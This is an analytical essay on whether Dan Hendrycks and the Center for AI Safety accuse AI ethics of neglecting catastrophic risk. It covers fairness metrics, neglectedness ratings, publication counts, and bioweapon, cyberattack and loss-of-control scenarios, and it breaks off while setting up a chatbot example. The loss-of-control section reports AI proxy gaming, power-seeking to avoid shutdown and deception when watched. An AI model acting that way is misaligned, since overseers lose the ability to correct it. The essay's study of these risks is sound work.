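# Dan Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety on whether AI ethics has neglected catastrophic risk

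## What Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety say about AI ethics

Dan Hendrycks is a machine learning researcher who directs the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an organisation that studies severe risks from AI and presses governments and companies to reduce them. Engineers know him for the GELU, a mathematical function used in GPT and other neural networks, and for MMLU, one of the leading tests of what language models know. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) set out four problems for their field: making models withstand attacks and unusual conditions, detecting hazards, steering what models aim at, and reducing the dangers of deployment. In 2023, CAIS published a one-sentence statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hendrycks's 2025 textbook opens with an overview of catastrophic AI risks.

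The work of Hendrycks and the Center for AI Safety rests on the view that the worst things AI could do get too little attention. Hendrycks's publications from 2022 to 2025 are milder than the criticism many people hear in this view, that AI ethicists concentrated on unfair algorithms and left out the possibility of disaster. The difference depends partly on what the names of the fields mean.

AI ethics is research on the moral and social effects of AI. Much of it concerns bias, privacy, accountability and other harms of systems in use. Fairness research, one part of the field, defines, measures and reduces unequal treatment of people or groups. But the term "AI ethics" can also be used more broadly. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* lists machine bias and surveillance as short-term issues and, for the 2100s onwards, the technological singularity,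 a hypothetical runaway growth of machine intelligence. On that definition, a philosopher who writes about machines outgrowing human control is doing AI ethics, so the charge that AI ethics has neglected catastrophic risk makes sense only if it refers to the narrower field.

AI safety is research on preventing AI systems from causing serious harm. Taken literally, this would include work on a biased sentencing tool, but the term is used more narrowly. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that safety researchers define their field more broadly than they apply the term, with work on algorithmic bias and misinformation among the examples. CAIS mostly uses the term to mean preventing large-scale harm. A catastrophic risk is a risk of devastating harm to vast numbers of people. An existential risk (x-risk) is a risk of human extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential.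 A pandemic that killed a hundred million people would be catastrophic but not existential.

### Fairness in the textbook

The best evidence of what Hendrycks thinks about fairness research is section 6.3 of his *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, which spends about eleven pages explaining it. The section begins with a dispute over COMPAS, software that more than 100 US jurisdictions have used to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica reported that COMPAS labelled Black defendants as higher risk more often than white defendants with nearly identical records. The software's makers replied that their scores were accurate because, within each of the three broad risk levels, the predicted rate of reoffending matched the real one.

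Both sides had a point. COMPAS produced more false positives among Black defendants (people predicted to reoffend who did not) and more false negatives among white defendants (people predicted not to reoffend who did). Its scores could still be right on average. The two sides disagreed about which of these facts makes a system fair. Adding to the problem, the software's workings were a trade secret, which was challenged in one lawsuit as a violation of due process.

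Fairness researchers have turned such intuitions into measures, and Hendrycks explains three. Statistical parity requires a system to make positive decisions at the same rate in every group, so a hiring program would have to pick the same share of men as of women. The textbook's companion page, *Fairness*, notes that a model can meet this requirement and still make inaccurate predictions that disadvantage certain groups. Equalized odds requires the false positive rate and the false negative rate to be equal across groups. Calibration requires predicted probabilities to match actual outcomes, so about 20% of the people to whom a model gives a 20% chance of defaulting on a loan should default. Applied to groups, calibration means that a given score carries the same information whichever group a person belongs to.

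Each of these sounds like something a fair system ought to have. The trouble is that it usually cannot have all of them.

Some arithmetic shows why. Take two groups of 1,200 defendants. In the first, half reoffend; in the second, 30% do. Suppose a program flags people as dangerous, and suppose it is equally reliable for both groups in two respects: 60% of the people it flags do reoffend, and it misses 30% of those who reoffend. (The first condition is the yes-or-no version of calibration. The second is half of equalized odds.)

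| | Group where half reoffend | Group where 30% reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 600 | 360 |
| Reoffenders the program flags (70%) | 420 | 252 |
| Everyone the program flags | 700 | 420 |
| Flagged, but do not reoffend | 280 | 168 |
| Do not reoffend | 600 | 840 |
| False positive rate | 280/600 = 47% | 168/840 = 20% |

So a person who will not reoffend has a 47% chance of a wrongful flag in the first group and a 20% chance in the second. Nobody wrote a prejudiced rule to get this result. If p is the share of a group that reoffends, v the share of flagged people who reoffend, and m the share of reoffenders whom the program misses, then

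false positive rate = p/(1−p) × (1−v)/v × (1−m)

The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the whole gap comes from the first, which is 1 for the group where half reoffend and 3/7 for the group where 30% do.

With a good enough predictor, the developers could insist on a 20% false positive rate in both groups. In the first group, the program would then flag 420 reoffenders and 120 others, so 78% of the people it flagged would reoffend, compared with 60% in the second group. Equalized odds would hold, but a flag would no longer mean the same thing in both groups. Statistical parity fails either way, because the program flags 58% of the first group and 35% of the second before the change, and 45% and 35% after it.

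Hendrycks states an impossibility theorem that no classifier can satisfy statistical parity, equalized odds and calibration together unless the groups have equal rates of the predicted outcome or prediction is perfect. The second exception is slightly too broad, because perfect prediction satisfies calibration and equalized odds but not necessarily statistical parity. If the outcome occurs in 50% of one group and 30% of the other, a perfect predictor flags the groups at those unequal rates. He concludes that developers can only pursue fairness under a particular definition, and that people will continue to disagree about which one to use.

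Hendrycks does not treat this as a reason to give up. Near the start of the section, he writes that unfair AI systems "can cause serious harm," and he goes through the ways bias gets into them. Amazon, for example, trained a résumé-screening program on past hiring decisions, and it marked down graduates of women's colleges. Deleting gender from the data does not solve the problem, because other details reveal it. Hendrycks finds one technical remedy promising, which is to train a second network to guess a person's race or politics from the first model's outputs and penalise the first model whenever the guess is correct. But he thinks technical fixes are not enough on their own, and also recommends independent audits, gradual deployment, legal reform and giving the people a system will affect a say in its design. Most fairness researchers would recognise this as a description of their own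 field.

### What the textbook leaves to others

Hendrycks comes closest to the supposed reproach in the introduction to his book, where he explains what he has left out. He writes that many present harms are "already well-addressed by others", naming harmful malfunctions, misinformation, privacy breaches, reduced social connection and environmental damage. For these he refers readers to Kate Crawford's book *Atlas of AI* and to a 2021 survey of harms from language models by Laura Weidinger and colleagues. His book concentrates on "novel risks posed by advanced systems", meaning large-scale and sometimes irreversible threats for which societies are unprepared.

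When Hendrycks calls harms such as misinformation and privacy breaches "well-addressed," he seems to mean that good accounts of them already exist and he need not write another. He is deciding what to put in a textbook, and he supports the phrase with two citations. Read this way, the remark is about the literature and is, if anything, a compliment to the people who wrote it. The phrase is unfortunate because it can also mean that a problem is under control, which nobody could say of these harms.

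Bias is not on the textbook's list of omitted harms. The introduction mentions it, with transparency and emergence (abilities or goals that appear unexpectedly in a model), among the challenges of making individual AI systems safer. So the textbook roughly distinguishes harms that other authors have described well from dangers that Hendrycks thinks they have not. It does not separate safety from ethics, and its title includes both words.

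The book still reflects a judgement about priorities. It gives fairness eleven of its roughly five hundred pages, and its opening chapter, on catastrophic risks, covers malicious use (people deliberately using AI to cause harm), races between developers, organisational failures and AI systems that escape control. An author can respect a field and still think an additional researcher would do more good elsewhere.

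### Is there an explicit accusation?

The textbook's introduction and its section on fairness do not say that AI ethics has neglected catastrophic risk. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* does not say so either. In that paper, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) credit researchers with "substantial effort" on current risks before they turn to rarer and graver ones.

Academic writing may be the wrong place to look for a grievance against AI ethics. In 2022 Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside published a series of posts called *Pragmatic AI Safety* on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many readers already worried about existential risk. In the fifth post they explain that *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* was for academics, many of whom would not have been receptive to a full discussion of existential risk. Hendrycks may have left out complaints about AI ethics to suit the same readers. If he had any, one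 would expect to find them in this series.

The fifth post calls some problems "extremely neglected", but its examples are the technical problems of training models not to seek power and getting them to make moral decisions. It does not blame ethicists for the gap. The series' one real criticism of AI ethics appears elsewhere, in a parenthesis. Hendrycks and Woodside favour machine ethics (building AI systems that behave ethically) and distinguish it from AI ethics, which they describe as "dominated by discussions of fairness, bias, and inequality". They add that Michel Foucault's influence on the field often leads it into "anti-normative positions", by which they seem to mean a reluctance to say what is right.

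Their criticism here is philosophical, although its first half sounds much like the popular charge. They do not say that AI ethicists ignored pandemics, cyberattacks or extinction, and one hostile parenthesis is weak evidence that Hendrycks built his case on the failings of another field.

His interviews add little. The chapter list for the Future of Life Institute's podcast *Dan Hendrycks on Catastrophic AI Risks* (3 November 2023, about two hours) covers topics from bioengineering and military races to deception by AI systems, but has no entry for AI ethics, which shows only what he prefers to talk about. His answer to a question about what safety researchers worry about is more useful. It appears in *Community Perspective*, a profile from AI2050, a research programme that made him a fellow. He says AI-made disinformation is concerning, but that there are "more extreme forms of malicious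 use", and names cyberattacks and the development of bioweapons. He therefore ranks an ongoing harm as less severe than these, but doesn't say whether people who study disinformation should study something else.

When Hendrycks asks people to change what they work on, he addresses machine learning researchers in general. Commenting on the 2021 paper in the Alignment Newsletter, he wrote that over a third of them should be working on safety problems, and that the main discussions could not stay inside the small effective altruism community, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He was criticizing the whole discipline, and partly his own allies for their habit of talking to one another. Some ethicists were willing to publish his work. On 28 May 2023 the Montreal AI Ethics Institute published Hendrycks's (2023) own summary of *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Publishing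 the summary did not amount to endorsing it, but it is some evidence against the idea that the two camps refuse to read each other.

### The argument in four premises

The charge of neglect is therefore something readers put together from several things Hendrycks says, some of them about fairness and most of them not. Put as charitably as possible, the argument has four premises:

1. Catastrophic risks from AI, including engineered pandemics, large cyberattacks and loss of control (people becoming unable to correct or stop AI systems that act against their interests), are grave enough to need serious work now.
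2. Fairness research does not address these risks.
3. Few people work on them, compared with other problems.
4. Giving them more attention need not cost work on ongoing harms such as discrimination and surveillance.

Hendrycks asserts the first premise outright, and the third about particular research problems. The second is an inference, since he never argues that fairness research fails to reduce catastrophic risk and explains the two in separate chapters. The fourth is also mostly implicit, in the idea that others are handling present harms while he works on novel ones.

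If all four premises are true, they support the conclusion that more people should work on catastrophic risk, but not that AI ethicists did something wrong. That would require a fifth premise, that catastrophic risk was their job, which Hendrycks does not supply. A cardiologist in a hospital with too few oncologists, for example, is not neglecting cancer by treating hearts, because treating cancer is not a cardiologist's job.

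## How Hendrycks decides which risks are neglected

The third premise is that few people work on catastrophic risk compared with other problems. It ought to be the easiest of the four to check, since one can count papers, but Hendrycks began with a rating scheme. He and Mantas Mazeika set it out in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* as advice to researchers choosing a problem.

### Importance, neglectedness and tractability

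Hendrycks and Mazeika judge a problem by its importance, neglectedness and tractability. Importance is the amount of risk that substantial progress would remove, neglectedness is how underexplored the problem is relative to others, and tractability is how much progress extra resources would probably bring. They aim to estimate what one more researcher could achieve, so a grave problem can still be a poor choice if many researchers already work on it or if nobody knows how to make progress on it.

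They also explain why a problem might be neglected. Companies may see no short-term gain in it, or most researchers may lack the skills to work on it. It may matter mainly for rare, very severe events or for the far future. Or people may not think it respectable. These are sensible guesses about why researchers avoid a topic, but they cannot show that researchers have avoided it. Some of these reasons also apply to fairness research. A firm with a profitable hiring program has little short-term reason to look for bias in it, and many engineers have no training in discrimination law.

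Importance has a special meaning in this scheme. A problem counts as more important if it is an existential risk and bears on several of the ways such a catastrophe could happen. Existential risk therefore comes first by definition, and the reason is permanence. Engineers measure reliability in "nines". A system that works with probability p has

k = −log10(1 − p)

nines, so 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine makes failure ten times rarer. For most systems the right number is a question of cost, because people can repair the damage and try again. A permanent failure is different, Hendrycks and Mazeika argue, because humanity cannot tolerate it even once.

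To see how demanding this is, suppose that each year carries a 1% chance of an irreversible catastrophe, or two nines of safety. The chance of getting through a century is then 0.99^100, or about 37%. Three nines a year would raise it to 90%, and four to 99%. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, suggest less than 0.001% per century as an example of a negligible existential risk, or about seven nines a year. But the formula needs a value for p. The makers of a hiring program can estimate its error rate from past decisions, but there is no record of past human extinctions from which to estimate the probability of one, so the nines express how much safety Hendrycks wants without measuring how far the world falls short of it.

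### Twelve problems, and no fairness

Hendrycks and Mazeika gave twelve research problems one to three dots on each measure.

| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial robustness (withstanding deliberate attacks) | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Anomaly detection (noticing unusual events) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Interpretable uncertainty (confidence estimates people can rely on) | 2 | 1 | 2 |
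| Transparency (understanding a model's inner workings) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Trojans (finding hidden behaviour that a secret trigger sets off) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Honest AI (models that do not assert what they hold to be false) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power aversion (models that avoid gaining needless power) | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Moral decision-making | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Value clarification (AI that does moral philosophy) | 3 | 3 | 1 |
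| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Machine learning for better decisions by political leaders | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The twelve differ more in neglectedness than in importance, where nine get full marks and the other three get two dots.

Hendrycks and Mazeika call the values rough estimates, and the fifth *Pragmatic AI Safety* post shows that they are impressions, though formed by people who knew the field well. In that post, Hendrycks and Woodside give value clarification three dots because, they say, nobody is working on it, and give moral decision-making three because a handful of people are. Honest AI also gets three, but they predict the number will soon fall because it is easy to interest other researchers in the idea.

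The table omits fairness and so gives no score for how neglected it is. The omission doesn't show that Hendrycks thinks fairness research is unimportant or already has enough people. The post limits its list to AI safety problems that suit experimental machine learning and that researchers can pursue without making models generally more capable. Much fairness research would meet both criteria, but the table leaves it out because the paper is about existential risk. The omission does imply that fairness has little bearing on human extinction, a judgement most fairness researchers would probably share.

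### A bias audit and an anomaly detector

The paper also includes an "x-risk sheet", a fifteen-item questionnaire on which researchers describe how their work affects existential risk. For the fourth item, they give a future scenario in which the research could prevent "the sudden, large-scale loss of life". Hendrycks and Mazeika answered it for an anomaly detection method, writing that if weapons of mass harm become easy to obtain, a detector could flag suspicious behaviour before anyone uses them. Elsewhere in the paper they imagine detectors that continually scan hospitals for new biological hazards.

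They did not fill in a sheet for a bias audit, a check on whether a system treats groups differently, so the example answer here is not theirs. In the *Overview*, Hendrycks and colleagues describe a real case in which software for picking out patients who needed extra care used past healthcare costs as a stand-in for sickness. Because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on white patients with the same needs, the software identified fewer than half as many Black patients as it should have. An audit could catch this and might well save lives, but one at a time, over years and across many hospitals, so the answer to the question about sudden loss of life is "not applicable".

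The item has a second half, however. If the first does not apply, researchers should describe a scenario in which their work would be highly beneficial, and the audit passes easily. It would do less well on a later item, a box to tick if the work depends strongly on expert supervision or human reliability. (Hendrycks and Mazeika say that no single answer settles whether research is relevant.)

The first half of the item sorts research by how the harm is distributed, not by how large it is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that audits prevent 200 deaths a year, and that a detector lowers the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 100 million people by one in a million. The detector then saves an average of 100 lives a year, half as many as the audits. If it lowers the chance by one in 100,000, it saves 1,000, five times as many as the audits. The comparison depends on the size of that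 reduction, which nobody knows to within a factor of ten.

### Work that would happen anyway

The second part of the sheet covers capabilities externalities, which are gains in a model's general ability that come as a side effect of safety research. For example, training a language model on users' preferences can make it more capable as well as more polite, because users like clever answers and dislike abuse. A more capable model can do more good or more harm, so the overall effect on safety is unclear. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both safety and general ability, and to show that safety has improved relative to general ability.

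Hendrycks's work suggests judging neglect by whether a safety property improves as models become more capable. Companies already spend heavily on capabilities, so a property that improves with them will improve without help from safety researchers, and one more researcher will add little. Researchers are needed for the properties that do not improve this way.

Two years later, CAIS tested which safety properties improve with general capabilities, and the results weaken the case that Hendrycks's method counts against fairness research. In *Safetywashing*, which lists Hendrycks as last author, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) collected the scores of 26 chat models on standard tests of ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They gave each model a single capabilities score based on the dimension along which the models differed most, which accounted for about 71%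 of the variation. They then checked whether models that ranked high on this score also ranked high on various safety tests. They treated correlations below 40% as low. For comparison, the ability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another.

| Test | What it measures | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| CrowS-Pairs | Stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Discrim-Eval | Group differences in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
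| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Stereotyped guesses when the facts are missing | −37.3% |
| MT-Bench | Fit with human preferences | 78.7% |
| GPQA | Hard science questions, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 77.7% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday morality | 82.2% |

All three bias tests fall below the line. With only 26 models, none of their correlations differs clearly from zero, while several tests that researchers had treated as measures of safety, including ETHICS, which Hendrycks helped to create, turned out to measure mostly ability. The minus sign for BBQ means that more capable models tended to do slightly worse. By Hendrycks's own standard, then, there is more reason to treat work on bias as distinct from ordinary AI development than there is for some work on alignment. The result also counts against the idea, which Ren and colleagues list among "dubious intuitive arguments",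 that debiasing needs no separate work because smarter models understand racism and will avoid it when told to.

Winogender, another bias test, is an exception, with a correlation of 75.6%. BBQ's unambiguous questions are another, at 76.8%. They supply the missing facts and so mostly test reading, and Ren and colleagues criticize Google DeepMind for nonetheless reporting them as a safety measure. They also note that a low correlation does not make a test a good one. The models tested were those of early 2024, so the pattern may not hold for current ones.

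### What the counts include

To quantify neglect, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in the *Overview* that about 2% of papers at top machine learning venues were relevant to safety, and that most of the rest aimed to build more powerful systems more quickly. They recommended that AI companies have at least 30% of their research scientists working on safety.

The 2% figure comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University, which defines safety research broadly. Its definition includes work on undesired bias and on building particular definitions of fairness into AI systems, but excludes arguments about what fairness means and most research on privacy-preserving machine learning. The 2% therefore includes a good deal of fairness research, so it is not a comparison between safety and ethics. Some of the remaining fairness research is in the 98%, although it does not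 make AI more powerful.

The 2% figure includes much of AI ethics, such as papers on bias, so the share for catastrophic risk is even smaller. This also makes the figure useless as evidence against AI ethics. The reference to top venues looks doubtful too, because ETO ran its classifier on English-language AI articles in general, and Semafor, a news site, reported the 2% as a share of all AI research. ETO's later update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, found rapid growth from a very low base, with an especially big jump in 2023.

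A fair comparison requires counting safety and ethics papers separately. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, first by keyword and then with a language model. They found 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two. Safety and ethics each made up just under 3% of the total. If "neglected" means neglected relative to ethics, safety was not neglected at these conferences.

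The sample may overrepresent ethics research. Two of the twelve conferences specialise in ethics and fairness, and they supplied 1,349 of the selected papers, while the one on secure and trustworthy machine learning supplied 112. Roytburg and Miller also did not count preprints or company reports, and a lot of safety research appears only in those forms. Their categories are debatable too. The safety keywords include explainability and jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its rules), so a "safety" paper may have nothing to do with catastrophe. Machine ethics, which Hendrycks favours, is on the ethics list.

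Roytburg and Miller also studied co-authorship and found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one camp. Their other results are less stark. Among authors with at least two papers, 51% had published on both safety and ethics. Chains of up to five co-authorships connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, which is less than the 21.5% expected by chance but slightly more than the 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers. Even a clear separation between the two fields would not show that either has too few researchers.

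Safety research has grown a great deal since Hendrycks and Mazeika made their table. Safety papers, not counting those on ethics and fairness, rose from 0.3% of those accepted at the three main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, before that year's NeurIPS. The growth is very uneven across topics. Of the 2,328 safety papers in total, 657 were about interpretability, which is close to what the table calls transparency, and 298 were about adversarial robustness. Hendrycks and Mazeika gave only three problems a single dot for neglectedness, and these were two of them, so their impressions have proved fairly accurate. Only nine papers were about AI control, the study of how to use a model safely even if it is working against its operators, and three were about biological risks. Researchers may publish such work elsewhere, but the third premise is much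 more convincing for AI control and biological risks than for AI safety as a whole.

Even an exact count would not show how many papers are enough. Whether eight per cent is enough depends on whether the danger is remote or could end civilisation, so the third premise relies on the first.

Lawmakers can take up a subject that few researchers study, so neglect in policy has to be judged separately from neglect in research. California and New York now have laws on frontier AI (the most capable models), so it is hard to argue that governments ignore the subject, though one cannot tell from a law how much work goes into carrying it out. Roytburg and Miller say that major international reports on AI safety focus on technical control and existential risk and largely pass over bias, while UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics does not address long-term catastrophic risks.

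### Did one field cause the other's neglect?

Even if the counts showed that hardly anyone works on catastrophic risk, that would not mean AI ethics was the cause. About 94% of the papers in Roytburg and Miller's sample belong to neither safety nor ethics, so safety could double in size without taking any authors from ethics. Most of the reasons Hendrycks and Mazeika give for neglect, such as corporate incentives and missing skills, also have nothing to do with ethicists.

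Respectability is the exception, because if ethicists ridiculed the idea of extinction, they might have put off researchers who would otherwise have studied it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the best-known writers on that risk, says in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’* that researchers who study AI bias have mostly treated the danger of extinction with contempt. He guesses that they want to broaden the vocabulary of those trying to prevent it. Alondra Nelson, who led work on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, supports a broad definition for a different reason. She says unchecked technology also threatens human rights and democracy. Yudkowsky is a party to the dispute, and his remark is about ethicists' attitudes, not their effect on research. To show that effect, one would have to find researchers who considered working on catastrophic risk and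 gave it up because of what ethicists thought, and publication counts cannot identify them.

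## Bioweapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and what fairness tests miss

The first premise is that catastrophic risks from AI are grave enough to need serious work now. Hendrycks makes his fullest case for it in the 2023 *Overview*, which he and his colleagues wrote for a general audience, with short fictional stories about how disasters might unfold. They sort these risks by cause into four groups. The cause is intentional in malicious use and structural in an AI race, where competition pushes governments and companies to deploy unsafe systems or hand decisions over to them. Organizational risks are accidents, such as a laboratory leaking a dangerous model or failing to prevent one from being stolen. With rogue AIs, the cause lies inside the system, which pursues goals that conflict with people's interests.

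One source of risk can worsen another. For example, a company in a hurry might spend less on information security and lose a model to thieves, who could then use it for an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues admit that the AI systems of 2023 could not contribute to every risk on their list, and that some of the disasters they describe are more likely than others. They ask what could go wrong, which identifies possible disasters but not how probable they are. The fairest way to judge the list three years later is to check which steps on each route to catastrophe have happened.

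### More people able to make a pathogen

On 20 March 1995, members of the cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas on the Tokyo subway, killing 13 people and seriously injuring 5,800. They wanted to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks and colleagues say the attack shows that some people want mass death and that a powerful new technology could make them far more dangerous.

They cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to technology to create new pathogens. They argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to that number, and that AI assistants could raise it by orders of magnitude. One success might be enough, because a disease can spread faster than anyone can respond. Omicron, a variant of COVID-19, infected a quarter of Americans and half of Europeans within 100 days of its detection.

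If N people capable of an attack each have a chance q of carrying one out in a given year, the chance of at least one attack is 1 − (1 − q)^N. This is close to Nq when Nq is small, so the chance grows roughly in proportion to the number of capable people. Suppose q is one in 100 million (an invented figure). The yearly chance is then about 0.03% with 30,000 capable people and about 3% with 3 million.

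This works only if q stays the same as the group grows, and it probably won't. The original 30,000 are mostly scientists with careers to lose and colleagues who might notice something. Newcomers who depend on an AI assistant might be more willing to attack but less likely to succeed, because they would still need equipment, materials and practice. The risk could therefore grow faster than the number of people or much more slowly.

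There is now good evidence that models have the knowledge. Virology experts developed and reviewed the 279 questions in the Virology Capabilities Test, which cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting but leave out explicitly hazardous material. Human experts scored 21.1% on the 107 questions that need no images, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which ranks its own model among the best performers on those questions. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested more than 30 models and said that they far surpassed PhD-level experts in aspects of chemistry and biology, as the news service MLex reported in *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025). The institute also found ways around the safeguards of every model it tested. But the *Beam* report cautions that the virology test measures relevant knowledge, not the ability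 to carry out an attack from start to finish. The evidence therefore supports the claim that expert advice is becoming easier to get, but it doesn't show how many more people could act on that advice.

Weber reported a more dramatic result in *Scientists unveil first AI-designed virus* (2026). Stanford scientists made 16 new viruses with the help of AI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the viruses were bacteriophages, which infect bacteria, not people. The blogger eukaryote also doubts, in *Did AI synthesize novel viruses?* (2026), that they were novel in any interesting sense. Eukaryote compares the work to training a language model on many copies of one poem, then giving it the opening line and getting back a version of the same poem, but would still like such research to stop.

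### A cyberattack that leads to war

The *Overview* discusses cyberattacks mainly in its chapter on the AI race, because the catastrophe they could cause is a war. AI makes attacks more frequent, more powerful and harder to trace. Some attacks damage physical systems, as in 2015, when a Russian military unit hacked the Ukrainian power grid and left more than 200,000 people without electricity for several hours. Attacks on this scale are rare, partly because they invite a military response. If AI helps attackers hide, they have less to fear, and the victim may strike back at the wrong country. If both sides have let software retaliate automatically, the exchange could escalate before anyone can intervene. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to the Flash Crash of 2010, when trading algorithms amplified an ordinary market fluctuation and wiped out a trillion dollars of stock value in minutes,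 although the market recovered far faster than a bombed city could.

A blackout of several hours is not a catastrophe in CAIS's sense, so the argument depends on the later steps, but most of the evidence concerns the first step. Abdullahi reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) that more than 100,000 software flaws had been recorded that year by mid-November, though this count includes flaws that people found without AI. Attackers had exploited only about 1% of the flaws that AI found, according to Poireault's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (2026). A researcher at VulnCheck, the security firm that produced the 1% figure, said that for now AI was helping people who look for flaws more than people who exploit them.

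Attackers exploit a small share of disclosed software flaws, but the number they exploit is growing. Google's threat researchers counted 5,045 newly disclosed flaws in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, according to *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month as AI fuels exploitation* (Greig, 2026). Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025, a monthly rate about two-thirds higher. The researchers attributed the increase to attackers quickly turning serious flaws into working attacks, and said hackers were getting better at using AI to do this.

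We can't infer much about catastrophic risk from either figure, because a single flaw in a power grid's control system could matter more than a thousand in obscure applications. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2023 that it was unclear whether AI would help attackers or defenders more, and it is still unclear. The first step of their argument has come true to a considerable extent, but the steps from there to a mistaken war still rest on reasoning about how governments would behave.

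### An AI system that escapes control

The third route begins without malice. Developers often cannot measure exactly what they want, so they give a system a measurable stand-in, or proxy, and the system may find a way to satisfy the proxy without doing what they wanted. OpenAI researchers once trained an agent on a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets. The agent scored more points by hitting the same three targets over and over than by following the course, even though it kept crashing, set the boat on fire and never finished the race. Hendrycks and colleagues call this proxy gaming. They expect more capable systems to be better at it, and to do more harm as people give them more to control.

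A wrong goal is manageable as long as people can correct it, but the *Overview* gives two reasons they might not be able to. The first is that power is useful for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot sent to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that, even though nobody gave it a wish to survive. The second is that an AI system might learn to deceive people by behaving well only while they are watching, much as Volkswagen programmed its cars to produce low emissions only under test conditions.

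Hendrycks and colleagues reduce the argument about power to three premises, which they call "plausible but not certain". The first is that people will have strong incentives to build powerful agents. The second is that imperfectly controlled agents will probably be easier to build than perfectly controlled ones, and still attractive to use. The third is that some of these agents will deliberately seek power over humans. The first two are hard to dispute, because companies now deploy agents widely and cannot guarantee how they will behave. The argument depends most on the third, which has the least evidence.

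### The case that AI is normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject much of this picture in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean that AI is a tool, that it will change society over decades, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic measures. They don't mean that it is harmless or minor, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies.

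On malicious use, Narayanan and Kapoor disagree more about how to prevent it than about whether it is dangerous. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way of distinguishing a marketer from a fraudster, so they doubt that anyone can build a model that cannot be misused. They would rely mainly on defences outside the model, in email filters, secure networks and checks on people who try to obtain what they need to make a biological weapon. The *Overview* also recommends some defences of this kind, but it wants companies to restrict access to the most dangerous models as well. Narayanan and Kapoor object that making models useless for finding software flaws would deprive defenders of a tool that determined attackers could build for themselves.

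The figures on software flaws give this objection some support. It is less convincing for pandemics, where Hendrycks and colleagues expect cheaper equipment to let people avoid existing checks. Nobody can vaccinate a population against a virus that does not exist yet, whereas a software company can fix a flaw before anyone exploits it.

Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that GPT-4's high score on the bar exam revealed little about whether it could practise law, because exams reward recall of knowledge, which language models are good at. A high score on the virology test may be equally poor evidence of laboratory skill. Their argument that AI spreads slowly is less helpful here, because it relies on safety rules and the time organisations need to change their habits, and neither would delay a criminal who wants to break into a network.

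Narayanan and Kapoor also expect regulation to stop companies from racing to the bottom on safety, as it did in aviation and meatpacking. But they leave military AI out of their analysis, so they do not dispute the claim that a cyberattack could lead to war.

They disagree most sharply with Hendrycks about loss of control. They accept that AI capabilities will probably keep increasing, but think people can prevent capable systems from gaining dangerous amounts of power. They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an advanced system does enormous harm by acting against its makers' intentions, "speculative", meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could settle the question. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They argue that a robot that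 steals paperclips because someone told it to fetch them quickly would never get a more important job, since organisations test systems on small tasks before trusting them with large ones.

The obvious reply is that a deceptive system would pass the small tests. Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem, and note that developers can catch it by examining a model's internals and using other AI systems. How reassuring this is depends on whether detection keeps up. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), written for the AI Security Institute, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let people catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected.

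So the sceptical case is compatible with much of the first premise. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to harden infrastructure and prepare for surprises, which is serious work on catastrophic risk even if they call it something else. But they deny that loss of control deserves drastic precautions, and they conclude that if AI is normal technology, problems such as entrenched discrimination and inequality matter far more than catastrophes.

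### Why a fairness test misses the attacker

The second premise, that fairness research does not address catastrophic risks, is true of the standard fairness measures. Equalized odds, for example, compares error rates between groups over many ordinary decisions, so a model can satisfy it while giving one attacker all the help he needs.

A hypothetical chatbot receives a million requests from English speakers and a million from Spanish speakers. In each group, ten people are attackers who want help with a weapon, and everyone else asks for something harmless. The chatbot refuses 1% of the harmless requests in each group. The table compares three versions of the chatbot that differ only in how they treat the twenty attackers.

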